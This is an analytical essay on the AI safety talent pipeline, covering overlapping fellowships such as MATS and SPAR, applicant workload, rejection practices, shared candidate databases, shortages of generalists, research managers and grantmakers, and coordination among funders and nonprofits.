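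Until summer 2026, each MATS stream reviewed its own applicants. That summer, MATS introduced central grading, which removed 1,187 people before they could apply to a stream, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). This saved mentors a lot of reading, but an applicant whom the grading misjudged lost her chance with every mentor at once. Under the earlier system, one mentor might have accepted her even if others had rejected her. Another fellowship is therefore worth more to her, provided it doesn't make the same mistake.

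### Experiments and protection against closure

Overlapping programmes can also try different ways of doing the same job. In April 2026, Kairos argued that AI safety had a greater shortage of generalists (people who run projects and organisations) than of researchers. Since then, MATS has added its track for founders and fieldbuilders, Gen Stream has run a pilot, and Kairos and Constellation have completed the first cohort of the Generator Residency. Nobody knows yet which format works best, so several small attempts are better than one large one. But the field will learn little from them unless the programmes publish comparable results, which they rarely do.

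The five questions apply well to Kairos Labs, the incubator Kairos is planning. Kairos acknowledges that Catalyze Impact, BlueDot and Halcyon already run incubators, but it sees a substantial gap in support for non-technical projects whose founders know the field well and care about its mission. The argument for Kairos Labs therefore depends on whom it would admit. After the first round, Kairos could ask the founders it admitted whether another incubator had offered them a place. If most say yes, the gap was smaller than Kairos thought. One commenter on the announcement worried that Kairos was taking on too much, and an incubator that fills a gap could still be a mistake if it took good managers away from SPAR.

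Applicants benefit from competition too. In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, a MATS fellow who had applied to every open fellowship argues that programmes get better fellows if they explain what they expect and set reasonable deadlines, because the best candidates have several offers. A programme with no rival can treat its applicants badly for longer before it notices any harm to itself.

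A second programme also protects the field if the first one closes. If Astra shut down, its mentors could apply to MATS, which already has housing, research managers and a way of choosing fellows. Rebuilding these could take a year or more. But the protection is weak if both programmes depend on the same donor, who might stop funding both at once. AISafety.com's jobs page offers no protection against the closure of the 80,000 Hours board, because it only filters that board's listings.

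### What overlap costs

Applicants pay for much of the overlap with their time. yeedrag spent 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to MATS:

- 4 hours on the general application
- 13 hours applying to particular streams
- 2 hours on the coding test
- 3 hours on a work test

Only the general answers are easy to reuse. If the engineer completed five applications this demanding and wrote the general answers only once, she would need 94 hours, more than two working weeks. Most applications are probably shorter, but she would still have to do them in the evenings and at weekends.

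Deadlines make this worse. The MATS fellow points out that a week may be enough for one programme's second round but not for several, and that spending 20 minutes on each of ten mentors takes over three hours before an applicant answers any questions. People with free time can manage this more easily than people with jobs, so a programme that sets its deadline on the same weekend as a larger rival partly selects for free time. Allowing two weekends would inconvenience the programme very little.

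Programmes also repeat each other's work when they review applications. SPAR would need 1,000 hours to read its latest 6,000 applications at ten minutes each, and other fellowships would then read answers from many of the same people. MATS lets people who applied for summer 2026 fill in a new application automatically from their old one, but applicants can't do this between MATS and SPAR.

Programmes can share application forms more easily than mentors. A researcher with three hours a week for supervision can't supervise twice as many people just because a second fellowship has invited her. Programmes that compete by offering mentors better support may persuade some people to supervise who had previously refused, but if they compete only for people who would have mentored anyway, they spend money on moving mentors from one programme to another.

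The three upper levels of the readiness grid have around 50 entries, and newcomers find the list confusing because the names rarely show who should apply. A programme can help by stating plainly whom it is for and which similar programme suits other people better. Few programmes like recommending a rival in their advertisements, but they can do it in a rejection letter, since they have already turned the applicant down.

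### Passing on promising applicants

Żurek makes four proposals for keeping good applicants whom a programme turns down. They are cheap compared with founding another fellowship, and programmes already follow some of them.

| Proposal | Practice by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| List similar programmes that are open, or soon will be, in rejection emails | Common in part: many letters recommend other organisations, though not always suitable ones |
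| Tell people when they met the standard but missed out | Some programmes do, including Lateral Workshop and ML4Good |
| Let near misses skip to the second round elsewhere | No clear example; some programmes make individual recommendations |
| Exchange applications or share a database | Informal exchanges, and a pilot by Kairos |

Most of the evidence on rejection letters comes from *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, which draws on letters from more than 20 organisations and uses a language model to find common features. The sample may not be typical, because the letters came from the author's colleagues and from organisations willing to help. Almost all of the organisations told people to reapply, and nearly half of the letters recommended BlueDot. Its introductory course is useful to a beginner, but an applicant who narrowly missed a place at MATS has usually gone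 well beyond that level.

ML4Good has seven versions of its letter to applicants. It puts those who narrowly missed a place on a waiting list, directs people who chose the wrong track to a better one, and encourages overqualified applicants to teach. SPAR has a separate letter for rejected applicants in its top 10%. Horizon does the most for the strongest people its career accelerator rejects. It invites them to a workshop in Washington at its own expense, gives them $400 in application-review credit and adds them to talent lists.

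None of these is quite the direct route into another programme's second round that Żurek wants. The MATS fellow suggests something close, in which the programme sends a letter of recommendation describing a rejected candidate's strengths and weaknesses and explaining why it had no place for them, with the candidate's answers attached. Such a letter takes much longer to write than a rejection, and it saves work only if the next programme trusts it. The fellow suspects that only large programmes such as MATS and Astra could make the practice normal. They should be able to start with a few dozen candidates they narrowly rejected, since their staff and mentors have already assessed them closely.

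Programmes currently exchange candidates by hand. In *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please*, Singh (2026) describes how he finds applicants for Frame, the fieldbuilding organisation he directs. He asks someone at an organisation such as BlueDot for its list of applicants who have agreed to share their details, searches it himself and moves the promising names into his own system. The applicants then have to answer similar questions again for Frame. *List of databases/job boards to source promising job candidates from* (gergo, 2024) lists at least eight separate collections of candidates, including those of BlueDot, GovAI, Successif and High Impact Professionals.

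Singh built a prototype of a shared system over a weekend. When he posted it, someone replied that Kairos was piloting Talent Commons, which was "almost exactly the shape" he was describing. A team with a grant could easily have lost a year this way.

Talent Commons is the most serious attempt so far to solve the problem. According to Kairos's *Head of Talent Operations*, it will let programmes such as MATS, GovAI and Horizon pass on leads, so that good matches no longer depend on someone thinking to ask a particular member of Kairos's staff. Kairos hopes it will become the usual place to look for candidates, and may later add a single application system for research programmes. According to GovAI's *Talent Program Manager*, GovAI also has a referral pipeline, which it may expand.

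80,000 Hours wants more "high-quality, shareable candidates" in its own database, especially from groups that hiring managers struggle to find, according to a copy of its job advertisement on Escape the City, a careers site. The two databases look like duplicates by most of the five questions, since both hold records of people who want to work on AI safety and both need staff to keep those records accurate. But 80,000 Hours has headhunters who search on an employer's behalf, while Kairos wants organisations to search for themselves. An advertisement for a Talent Commons engineer on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists 80,000 Hours among the organisations the database should connect. If that happens, candidates could correct their details once for both services.

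A shared database could also take away the second chances that make overlap useful. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* proposes recording why each programme rejected an applicant, with "long-shots" as one of the categories. Suppose MATS misreads the engineer's application and records her as a long shot. If Astra sees the entry and her chance there falls from 30% to 10%, her chance of at least one offer falls from 51% to 37%. If MATS instead wrote her a recommendation letter that raised her chance at Astra to 50%, her chance of at least one offer would rise to 65%.

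Kairos says candidates will always be able to see everything on their profiles, add to it and leave the system. This helps with factual errors, but the engineer can't easily correct a reviewer's opinion of her. Programmes would do better to share her answers, her work tests and any recommendation, and to keep their reasons for rejecting her out of the database.

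## Which roles and people the programmes miss

A shared database can help only people who have applied for something, so it won't help an employer whose ideal candidate found no fellowship for her kind of work. The field has many jobs that no fellowship prepares people for, but that alone doesn't show a shortage. Nobody runs an AI safety fellowship for accountants, for example, because organisations can hire an accountant who has never thought about AI.

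### How to recognise a shortage

The best evidence of a shortage is a job that an employer has advertised on reasonable terms and failed to fill. The number of qualified applicants is also useful if the employer explains what it means by "qualified". A list of projects that an organisation can fund but has nobody to run helps too.

Vacancies can mislead, though. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that when an organisation can't replace its leader, a researcher may take over out of duty, which fills the vacancy and hides the problem from outsiders. In other cases, an organisation isn't growing for reasons that training more candidates wouldn't fix. MATS found in its interviews with employers that some large organisations had room for more people but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits.

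Salaries are another clue, since employers who can't find a certain kind of worker should eventually offer more money. According to *Talent Constraints*, technical jobs typically pay better than fieldbuilding jobs, and leading an organisation often brings no more reward than technical research. This gap could exist even if good managers are scarce, because AI companies presumably bid up researchers' pay. But an organisation that has spent a year looking for a head of operations should at least try offering a higher salary before concluding that no suitable person exists. Kairos now offers generalists $105,000 to $145,000, and up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area.

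### Whether generalists are the scarcest

In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation argued in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* that the hardest jobs to fill were no longer in research. They named generalists such as programme managers and fieldbuilders, as well as founders, communications staff, chiefs of staff, and senior operations people who know a subject such as cybersecurity. They based this on two years of running programmes, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders.

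They counted about 20 research fellowships, with the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows mentioned earlier, and roughly seven fellowships for other kinds of work, with around 300 fellows in total. That is seven or eight research fellows for every fellow in other work. By the same account, the existing workforce is also mostly researchers, with a few thousand of them and a few hundred people in other roles. If those figures are 3,000 and 300, the ratio is ten to one, and the fellowships are training slightly more non-researchers than the field would need to keep its present mix. Neither ratio shows that the mix is wrong, though someone who already believes it is can object to both.

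The figures on applicants are much better evidence. Kairos and Constellation say that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified people, while many other vacancies get hundreds of applications but five or fewer from people who meet the core requirements. An employer with five good applicants can fill one job, but if the same five people apply to ten organisations with one vacancy each, at least five jobs will stay empty.

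The result depends heavily on the core requirements, which include strong commitment to the mission and good knowledge of AI safety as well as general competence. An excellent charity manager who first read about AI risk last month would not meet them. The figures come from the two organisations' own experience and anecdotes from their networks, without a list of vacancies, so it is impossible to tell how many applicants lacked only knowledge of the field.

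Kairos and Constellation used the same post to launch the Generator Residency, a programme for generalists, so they had a reason to make the shortage look large. But they may equally have started the residency because they had seen the shortage themselves. Kairos also runs SPAR, which mostly trains researchers, so the argument wasn't entirely in its own interest.

Uladzislau Linnik and Enisa Ismaili's *AI safety is maturing* (2026) provides a partial check on the Kairos post, because Linnik and Ismaili learned of that post only when they were finishing their own. They approached about 20 organisations, and had completed seven interviews and received one written response when they published. Several participants said that open hiring rounds hadn't worked well for generalist jobs. Someone who matches candidates with employers reported that about half of the roles they filled in a year were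 close to operations. But the leader of a small research organisation said that hiring wasn't among its main problems, since a referral had solved its latest hiring problem.

Linnik and Ismaili are generalists trying to enter the field, and they warn that this makes them more likely to see a shortage of generalists. They also spoke mostly to fieldbuilding and governance organisations. Even so, many employers probably can't easily find generalists who already know AI safety. Nobody has shown that this is the most severe shortage. That would require comparable counts of qualified applicants for senior research, grantmaking and every other scarce role.

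The shortage also doesn't extend to all office work. Kairos and Constellation separate "hard ops", such as finance and law, from "soft ops", such as managing a fellowship. Organisations can usually hire outsiders for hard ops, but for soft ops they want people who know the field well enough to notice opportunities an outsider would miss. *Talent Constraints* adds that senior operators are especially scarce. This can also hold back research, because an organisation may be unable to take on several more researchers until it has someone who can manage a larger staff.

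### New programmes for generalists

The Generator Residency ran in Berkeley from 15 June to 28 August 2026, with a stipend of $6,000 a month plus housing and travel. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026), experienced generalists and researchers advised the 27 residents as they worked on their own projects. The residents had a few weeks to meet people and refine their ideas before settling on a project.

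Others in the field already use some of the results. Bryan Sukidi built much of Talent Commons, the shared candidate database. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton organised Lateral Workshop, a free three-day event for professionals considering a move into AI safety. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers, most of whom presumably had little management training, and piloted a series of workshops for people like them. Chanden Climaco helped bring 40 top competitive debaters to Lighthaven for a weekend, hoping to convince them that AI safety matters.

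Most residents worked on finding, training or connecting other people. Only a few spent the summer mainly helping a particular leader or employer. For example, Matt Handzel and Eliana Du worked as chiefs of staff, and Andrew Wei did recruiting and strategy for METR. The residency therefore gives employers good evidence about whether someone can start a project, but less about whether they could run the finances, contracts and hiring of a 60-person organisation for three years, which is closer to what employers looking for senior operators need.

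Kairos calls the first cohort successful but gives no placement figures. The original aim was for most residents who wanted jobs to find full-time ones within 12 months of the programme's end, so nobody can fairly judge the programme on that measure until August 2027. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be particularly useful, because the organisers wanted people with initiative, who often find work without a residency.

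MATS responded with the track for founders and fieldbuilders that it added in autumn 2026. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* explains that funding is growing faster than organisations can use it, and that the field has more promising ideas than managers to carry them out. Its mentors offer quite different kinds of work:

- Halcyon Futures wants its generalist fellows to search a database of thousands of people for matches with the companies it backs.
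- Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems have interests that people should take into account, wants help running events or supporting its staff.
- A stream on headhunting and operations asks for experience such as five years at a top consultancy, early work at a start-up that grew quickly, or having led a fellowship.
- Erwan suggests that a fellow might recruit from a particular group, such as elite military units or winners of mathematics olympiads.

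The last two are especially promising because they could bring in people whom student groups and research fellowships rarely reach. But the track also takes founders, and a fellow who starts a security company will need to hire operations staff herself. To show that it was reducing the shortage, MATS would have to report results for founders and other fellows separately. The autumn programme runs until 4 December 2026, so placement results won't be available for some time.

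Gen Stream, an early-stage programme in London, is for people who aren't ready for Generator or can't go to the United States. Its founders were early-career generalists who had struggled to enter the field. Its organisers look for judgement and general competence more than credentials, and warn that a cohort may not run if too few suitable people apply.

Kairos says that many more people have started moving from research into generalist work since April, so the shortage may already be shrinking. Before Generator started, Kairos and Constellation estimated that Pathfinder and Astra together produced only five to ten newly hired fieldbuilders a year. If most of Generator's 27 residents want fieldbuilding jobs, employers will soon have far more candidates to choose from. In that case, funders should check how many of them get hired before paying for several more such programmes.

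### Organisers from other movements

Kairos and Constellation focused their outreach "very intensely" on people who run effective altruism and AI safety groups, according to a reply under their post, apparently from the organisers. This makes sense for a first cohort that had to be ready in two months, but it also means that a shortage of applicants could partly reflect where employers and programmes look.

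*Talent Constraints* says that almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders exist outside AI safety, apart from effective altruism. When a reader questioned this, its author, Weronika Żurek, replied that such people exist but are hard to find, because no community brings together fieldbuilders from different fields and few have the word in their job title. Another commenter was astonished by the claim and pointed to the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation that is about 130 years old and has chapters across the country. Labour, religious, health and voter-registration movements also employ people who recruit volunteers, train local leaders and keep groups going when those leaders move on. The commenter suggested that AI safety organisations either weren't looking in the right places or were content with the people they had.

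The commenter is clearly right that these organisers exist, and an employer could find many of them by searching for "community organiser" instead of "fieldbuilder". It is less clear whether they could do the job. Żurek argues that even a junior fieldbuilder needs to understand existential risk, know the organisations and many of the people, and have good views on strategy, much of which can't be learned in a reading group. Someone choosing fellows, for example, has to know which skills employers will want next year.

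Several of Linnik and Ismaili's interviewees took a different view. They thought a capable senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist jobs in weeks, while professional judgement takes years to develop. One organisation had hired someone with no AI safety experience to work with outside institutions, and reported that it had become much more efficient. The participant with the most hiring experience thought nonprofit work was the best sign of a good operations candidate.

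Both sides have a point, and the answer probably depends on what decisions the person will make. A union organiser who has kept 50 local branches alive could be better at supporting student groups than a recent graduate who knows interpretability in detail. But she would be a riskier choice for deciding which research agendas deserve a fellowship, at least in her first year. An employer could hire her to run the groups and have a colleague who knows the field help with the curriculum. The two would cost more than one person who could do everything, but employers say that person is very hard to find.

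Some people have already moved into AI safety from outside the community. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, the announcement of a careers event, features Joping Chai, who joined Apollo Research after working at the consultancy BCG X, the online retailer Shopee and Singapore's Public Service Division. Yordanos Asmare leads people operations at the research lab FAR.AI after more than a decade in venture capital, start-ups and nonprofits. These cases show that prior membership of the community isn't always necessary, but not how often such moves work, because the organisers of an event about getting into the field will naturally invite people who succeeded.

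### Senior researchers and research managers

Employers have too few supervisors, which makes them rely on mentors' references and also limits how many people they can hire. In its interviews, MATS found this limit even at organisations with the money to take on more juniors. MATS presents its findings as impressions, and it depends on donors who want to relieve this shortage. But the findings fit with employers' difficulty in hiring while thousands of people are finishing fellowships.

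No fellowship can turn a beginner into a senior researcher in 12 weeks, but a programme can help existing senior researchers supervise more people by employing research managers. Suppose a senior researcher has six hours a week for supervision and each junior needs two. She can supervise three people. If a research manager handles planning, deadlines and routine problems, so that each junior needs only one hour with her, she can supervise six.

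*Talent Constraints* says that research managers are particularly hard to find, although a good one needn't be an outstanding researcher. The job is therefore a sensible option for people who understand research but don't especially enjoy doing it. Linnik and Ismaili's interviewees disagreed about how much research experience the job requires. One thought a strong project manager with no research experience would struggle, while another thought seniority mattered more. SPAR is one of the programmes looking for research managers. Kairos plans to hire them to support its newer mentors, which should also let it accept mentors it would otherwise consider too inexperienced.

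A good researcher who moves into management still does less research. If she was about to make an important discovery, supervising three more juniors might not make up for losing it. The best people to recruit first are probably those who have tried research and found that they are better at helping others do it, including some of the fellows who finish MATS without a job.

### Security specialists and grantmakers

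The case for more security specialists rests partly on job advertisements. *Talent Constraints* cites an analysis in which nearly half of the jobs at AI companies on the 80,000 Hours board required information-security skills. In a 2023 survey, people in the field also often said they needed security experts. These specialists protect a company's models from theft, for example, and regulators need some too.

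A job advertisement doesn't show that an employer is struggling to find someone. AI companies can recruit from the whole security industry, and someone who is good at protecting servers may need little knowledge of existential risk to protect a model. The 80,000 Hours job board is also selective, and may list a higher share of these companies' security jobs than of their other jobs. Figures on how long the jobs stay open would be better evidence of a shortage. MATS now has a systems security track, and a Generator resident was building a way to match people interested in AI security with projects that don't need a mentor. Żurek thinks further programmes could be valuable, but says this depends on how models such as Claude Mythos change security work. A programme that teaches people to find routine software flaws could be out of date by its second cohort.

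The evidence on grantmakers is stronger because funders describe work they aren't doing. *Talent Constraints* reports an estimate by Julian Hazell, formerly a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, together distributing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the total were $300 million, each would be responsible for $5 million to $10 million on average. A new chief of staff at Coefficient Giving wrote that the team was "stretched really thin" and that it felt painful to pass up some opportunities. The chief of staff was encouraging people to apply for jobs there, so the comment was partly an advertisement, but Hazell and other grantmakers have said much the same.

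These teams can grow, but their workload could grow faster. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled over the same period. In the spring of 2026, the odds on a prediction market were 84% that Anthropic would go public before the end of March 2027. Going public would let many of its employees sell shares and donate the proceeds.

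It is less clear whom funders should hire. 80,000 Hours says people usually become grantmakers after becoming experts in a field. Yet Hazell joined Coefficient Giving straight from graduate school, and one of its technical grantmakers says even junior staff can help develop its strategy. Critics worry that people with little experience of political advocacy are judging advocacy proposals. An AI governance grantmaker whom Żurek interviewed replied that moving a senior person into grantmaking takes them away from other important work. The grantmaker also thought advocacy experience was less useful than it sounds, because even advocates rarely learn which of their actions worked.

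The first of these arguments is persuasive, but the second can support either side. If advocates with years of practice can't tell what works, a junior grantmaker reading their proposals will find it at least as hard. An adviser who knows how Congress handles a bill could still notice that a proposal's timetable was impossible, and she could advise for a few hours a month without leaving her job.

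Funders can also make a grantmaker's job smaller by separating the project from the person who will run it. At present an applicant usually has to find a problem, design a project and show that she is the right person to run it, and a grantmaker has to assess all of this at once. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes, even if the writer doesn't want to carry it out, and helps look for someone who will. A funder could assess more people in the same time if someone else had already examined the project. BlueDot is also preparing a course on the basics of grantmaking, though neither the course nor the proposal scheme will produce an experienced grantmaker quickly.

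### Experienced professionals

Employers say they want senior staff, and many experienced people say they want to move into AI safety. *Talent Constraints* describes the problem as a trade-off, because most candidates are either committed juniors with little experience or experienced people with little commitment to the mission. A commenter on Linnik and Ismaili's post, who runs a career bootcamp, was surprised to hear of any shortage. The bootcamp has relatively many accomplished professionals, often generalists interested in AI safety, and the commenter asked for introductions to employers who couldn't find such people.

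We can't tell from one bootcamp's participants how many people employers are missing, and nobody had tested those participants in the jobs. But the comment fits with what Linnik and Ismaili heard about hiring. Most of their interviewees found people through personal connections. Hiring managers who had spent their careers in AI safety or effective altruism found it hard to interpret experience in government or consulting. Some also seemed to treat unfamiliarity with the field as a lack of commitment to it. A civil servant might care deeply about AI risk without knowing the field's jargon.

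Commitment is worth checking, because a head of operations who doesn't share an organisation's aims could take it in the wrong direction. An interviewer can check it by asking what an applicant has read, what she would give up to do this work and which risks she thinks are exaggerated. The interviewer would learn more from her answers than from whether she has been to the right conferences.

Several organisations already advise people in mid-career, but an hour of advice gives an employer little evidence about a candidate. The most demanding programmes provide that evidence, though many experienced people can't take part. Lauren Ochotnicka welcomed the Generator Residency as a first step, but pointed out that people with decades of experience can't necessarily move to California for 6 to 12 weeks. Someone with two children at school will find such a move hard whatever the stipend.

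Short events are easier to attend. Lateral Workshop lasts three days, and Kairos plans to extend its workshops to mid-career people. Such events can explain the field and introduce people to employers, which may be all that a strong candidate needs. Someone whose experience is harder to interpret might gain more from a small paid project done from home, such as redesigning an organisation's hiring process over six weekends. The employer would see her work and could introduce her to others, and she would learn whether she liked the field before leaving her current job.

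### People outside the United States and Britain

Most of the programmes for generalists are in Berkeley or London. A commenter on *Talent Constraints* complained that discussions of talent usually concern people in the United States and Europe, especially Britain, and that the few opportunities open to everyone are for technical people. People elsewhere also face citizenship rules for government jobs, and the job board and some grants don't cover every region.

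Linnik's own career shows how location can make other disadvantages worse. Linnik had run operations and finance for small architecture and IT consultancy businesses in former Soviet countries. That experience didn't transfer directly to nonprofits in Britain, the European Union or the United States, where the rules differ and few employers knew the companies. Linnik also lived far from where people in AI safety meet, and the field fills many jobs through personal connections.

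This evidence comes from people looking for work, and nobody has counted how many good candidates the field loses because of where they live. Counting vacancies wouldn't show what is missing either, because a country with no AI safety organisation has no unfilled AI safety jobs, however useful the work there might be. To find out, a funder would have to ask what someone could achieve in that country, for example by advising a government that is about to write its first AI law.

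Remote programmes help with the early stages. People in many countries can take a BlueDot course or join SPAR, and two Generator residents were helping SPAR set up projects for generalists. Kairos is hiring someone to work with student organisers worldwide. But a student in Lagos who does well in these programmes may still have to move to London for a job, if she can get a visa. Employers could do more by hiring remotely for work that doesn't depend on the office, and Kairos is already remote-first. For local policy work, a funder might pay an experienced person for a year to find out whether their own government wants help, before trying to set up an institute.

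### How automation changes the need for training

All these estimates assume that people will keep doing roughly the same jobs. In late 2025, some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" within three years. They were moving towards AI agents that could write an entire software feature by themselves. Interviewees expected employers to want fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years.

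They didn't think AI would make it easier for beginners to contribute. Experienced engineers could see when an agent had designed something badly and tell it how to improve the design. Junior engineers often accepted whatever it produced, and someone later had to rewrite the code. An agent may do in an hour what used to take a junior engineer a week, but someone still has to notice when its experiment doesn't answer the question.

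MATS sorts research staff into three types. "Iterators" run experiments within an established line of research, "connectors" start new lines of research, and "amplifiers" help others work, for example as managers. Technical organisations still strongly preferred iterators, but most of those interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more of the daily experiments. MATS thinks programmes may do more good by training people to set research agendas than by supplying more people to follow existing ones.

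These forecasts come from people who were busy hiring. When a reader asked how well MATS's 2024 report on the same subject had held up, MATS said it hadn't formally checked, but thought the three types were still useful and the earlier predictions roughly right in direction. This is a weak basis for redesigning a fellowship around the jobs of 2028, particularly when employers still want iterators.

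Kairos and Constellation also argue for generalists because they think it plausible that AI will take over safety research sooner than most other work. But much junior generalist work consists of sorting applications, writing emails and arranging events, and AI agents can already do some of this. Kairos has had to automate large parts of its operations and screening to cope with the number of applicants. The work that remains, such as calming an unhappy mentor or deciding whom to trust, takes experience.

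So automation strengthens the case for training judgement more clearly than the case for any one role. A fellowship could ask participants to find several mistakes in an AI-written experiment, then have a mentor discuss the ones they missed. A programme for generalists could do the same with a budget or an event plan. The software engineer would probably do well at this, because years of reviewing other people's code have taught her where mistakes tend to be.

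It is harder to know what programmes should do about beginners. Senior people mostly learned their judgement by doing the junior work that AI agents are taking over, so employers who stop hiring juniors will have fewer seniors later. That shortage will matter a great deal if people are still supervising AI research in ten years. But if AI systems can set good research agendas by themselves in three years, a beginner who starts now might never catch up with them, and programmes would do better to train people who can contribute within a few months.

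## How independent nonprofits divide the work

If employers need generalists and most programmes train researchers, it would make sense for some programmes to switch, but nobody has the authority to make them because MATS, BlueDot, Kairos and the others each have their own board, staff and donors. They would probably all agree that they want to reduce existential risk, but that goal is broad enough to fit almost any programme they might run.

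### A model with two organisations

In an invented case, two organisations both run introductory courses. One alone would produce 10 units of benefit, but together they produce 14, because the first would have taught some of the second's recruits anyway. One organisation that trains generalists would produce 6 units, and two would produce 8.

| What the two organisations do | Combined result |
|---|---|
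| Both run courses | 14 |
| One runs courses, one trains generalists | 16 |
| Both train generalists | 8 |

If one of the two organisations switches, the field gains 2 units, but the one that switches may lose credit with donors. Suppose donors credit each organisation with half of the courses' result while both run them. Each then gets credit for 7 units. If one leaves, its credit falls to 6, while the other's rises to 10 without any change in its work. A director who cares only about the total should switch anyway, but she will have to explain to her donors why her results fell by a seventh.

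Donors could remove this problem by asking how much the second organisation adds. It adds 4 if it keeps running courses (14 − 10) and 6 if it trains generalists.

Even if both directors care about the total, they have to talk, or one of them has to announce a decision first. If both read about the shortage of generalists and switch, the field gets 8 units and has no courses. If each tosses a coin to decide, the four equally likely outcomes average 13.5 units, slightly worse than if neither had moved.

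The two directors also have to agree on the numbers. An organisation that has only taught online courses might be bad at training generalists and produce 3 units instead of 6, in which case switching would lower the total to 13. The directors can also disagree about what is worth producing. One who expects AI to take over most research within three years may value generalists twice as highly as the other does. The directors can therefore want different plans even if both are honest and well informed.

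Rethink Priorities, working with the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, surveyed 25 people at a 2024 meeting for leaders of effective altruism's community-building organisations. The survey asked what share of the community's money should go to AI safety over the next five years, and answers ranged from about 5% to about 45%. Some respondents work mainly on other problems, so AI safety fieldbuilders would presumably disagree less. But *Survey of AI safety*, which covered a different gathering of leaders, was partly a response to disagreements about how the AI safety community itself was allocating resources.

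### How organisations settle into their tasks

Most organisations keep doing roughly what they started with. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the students who started MATS wanted a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. They got their first grant, of $250,000, in 2019, and their first cohort had five fellows. MATS has since added tracks for policy and for founders, but most of the people it accepted in summer 2026 had still listed empirical research as one of their choices. An organisation attracts staff, mentors and applicants for its first task, so it is usually better at that task than a newcomer would be. It may also keep doing that task long after another has become more useful.

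When an organisation gives up a task, it helps others most if it says so clearly and someone is ready to take over. On 4 September 2026, Coefficient Giving passed its grants for people changing career to BlueDot, along with money to support them, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide from a platform for public grant proposals. Applicants knew where to go, and Coefficient Giving freed staff for larger grants.

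The Long-Term Future Fund managed its exit less well. It gave about $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and announced its closure in August 2026. It had therefore cut most of its grantmaking a year or more before it told applicants it was closing. It is sending about $2.8 million to existing applicants and other projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. As of 1 November, Manifund had found no public record of any grants from the successor.

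A lot of coordination is more casual than this. Staff who share an office at LISA can find out over lunch that another organisation is planning the same workshop. A researcher who mentors for two fellowships can tell both that their deadlines clash. These conversations take almost no effort, but they leave out anyone who works far from London or Berkeley, and someone has to pay for the office. Resolution, a new research organisation, says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it plans to spend part of its grant on shared infrastructure it depends on. More organisations that benefit from a shared workspace could do the same.

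Funders influence the division of work more directly, because hundreds of organisations learn from a call for proposals what they might be paid to do. Coefficient Giving planned to spend about $5 million on a 2026 call for projects that help people into careers with high social impact. It received 474 applications and moved 111 organisations to a second stage, and the total came to about $13 million. The call covered global health and animal welfare as well as catastrophic risks. Some applicants were surely planning this work already, but others probably designed a project because funding was available.

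### Meetings and standing groups

The 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, held near Santa Cruz, California, brought together 39 leaders to discuss funding and public communication. According to the *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 post event summary* (2024), they rated their likelihood of recommending it at 8.94 out of 10, and 88.5% found it more valuable than their usual use of the time. The organisers reported new funding leads, plans for joint projects and a greater willingness to speak publicly.

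One commenter, who had spent many years on direct work, found these results underwhelming. An organiser disagreed, saying that people who had attended several times thought this forum was one of the best. Both may be right, because leaders can enjoy a meeting and learn a lot without changing what their organisations do. In the results listed in the summary, no organisation dropped a task so that another could do it. If each person spent three days on the forum, it took 117 days of senior staff time, and avoiding a single duplicate programme could save that much. To find out whether the forum had prevented any duplication, the organisers would have to ask attendees what they had since stopped, started or handed over.

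The survey found agreement on one question about who should do what. Respondents thought the top 20 universities should have separate student groups for effective altruism and AI safety, and so few disagreed that a funder could act on the finding. The survey is weaker evidence about exact amounts, since respondents had 30 minutes for all the questions and several said they might have answered differently with more time.

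An annual meeting can't help organisations much with events that happen between meetings. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos, for example, dozens of AI safety and governance organisations each followed the news, decided whether to respond and wrote their own statement, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs donate money, says the organisations duplicated work, missed opportunities and contradicted one another in public.

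Founders Pledge gave $301,600 to Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit that runs standing coordination groups across about 130 organisations. The groups cover AI policy and biosecurity, in the United States and internationally. Their members share information and agree on strategy in advance so they can respond together. Other organisations started two of the international groups but handed them to Future Matters because they couldn't keep them going.

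The grant works out at about $2,300 per organisation, less than many of them would spend on a week of one person's time. That seems a good price if the groups save each member even a few days of repeated work a year. Founders Pledge describes the groups' purpose but gives no results yet, and it has an interest in presenting its own grant well. Members might also agree too readily. Some of the contradictory statements about Mythos may have reflected real disagreements, which policymakers ought to hear about.

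These groups mostly serve policy organisations. Fieldbuilders could copy the idea with little effort by sharing a calendar of planned launches, application deadlines and closures. In the hypothetical case, this calendar would have stopped both organisations from dropping their courses at the same time.

### How much Coefficient Giving decides

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, it committed slightly more than in all of 2025.

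Manifund lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice when one funder gives to another.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Open to general applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | For fieldbuilding, yes |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | No |
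| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | No |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | No |
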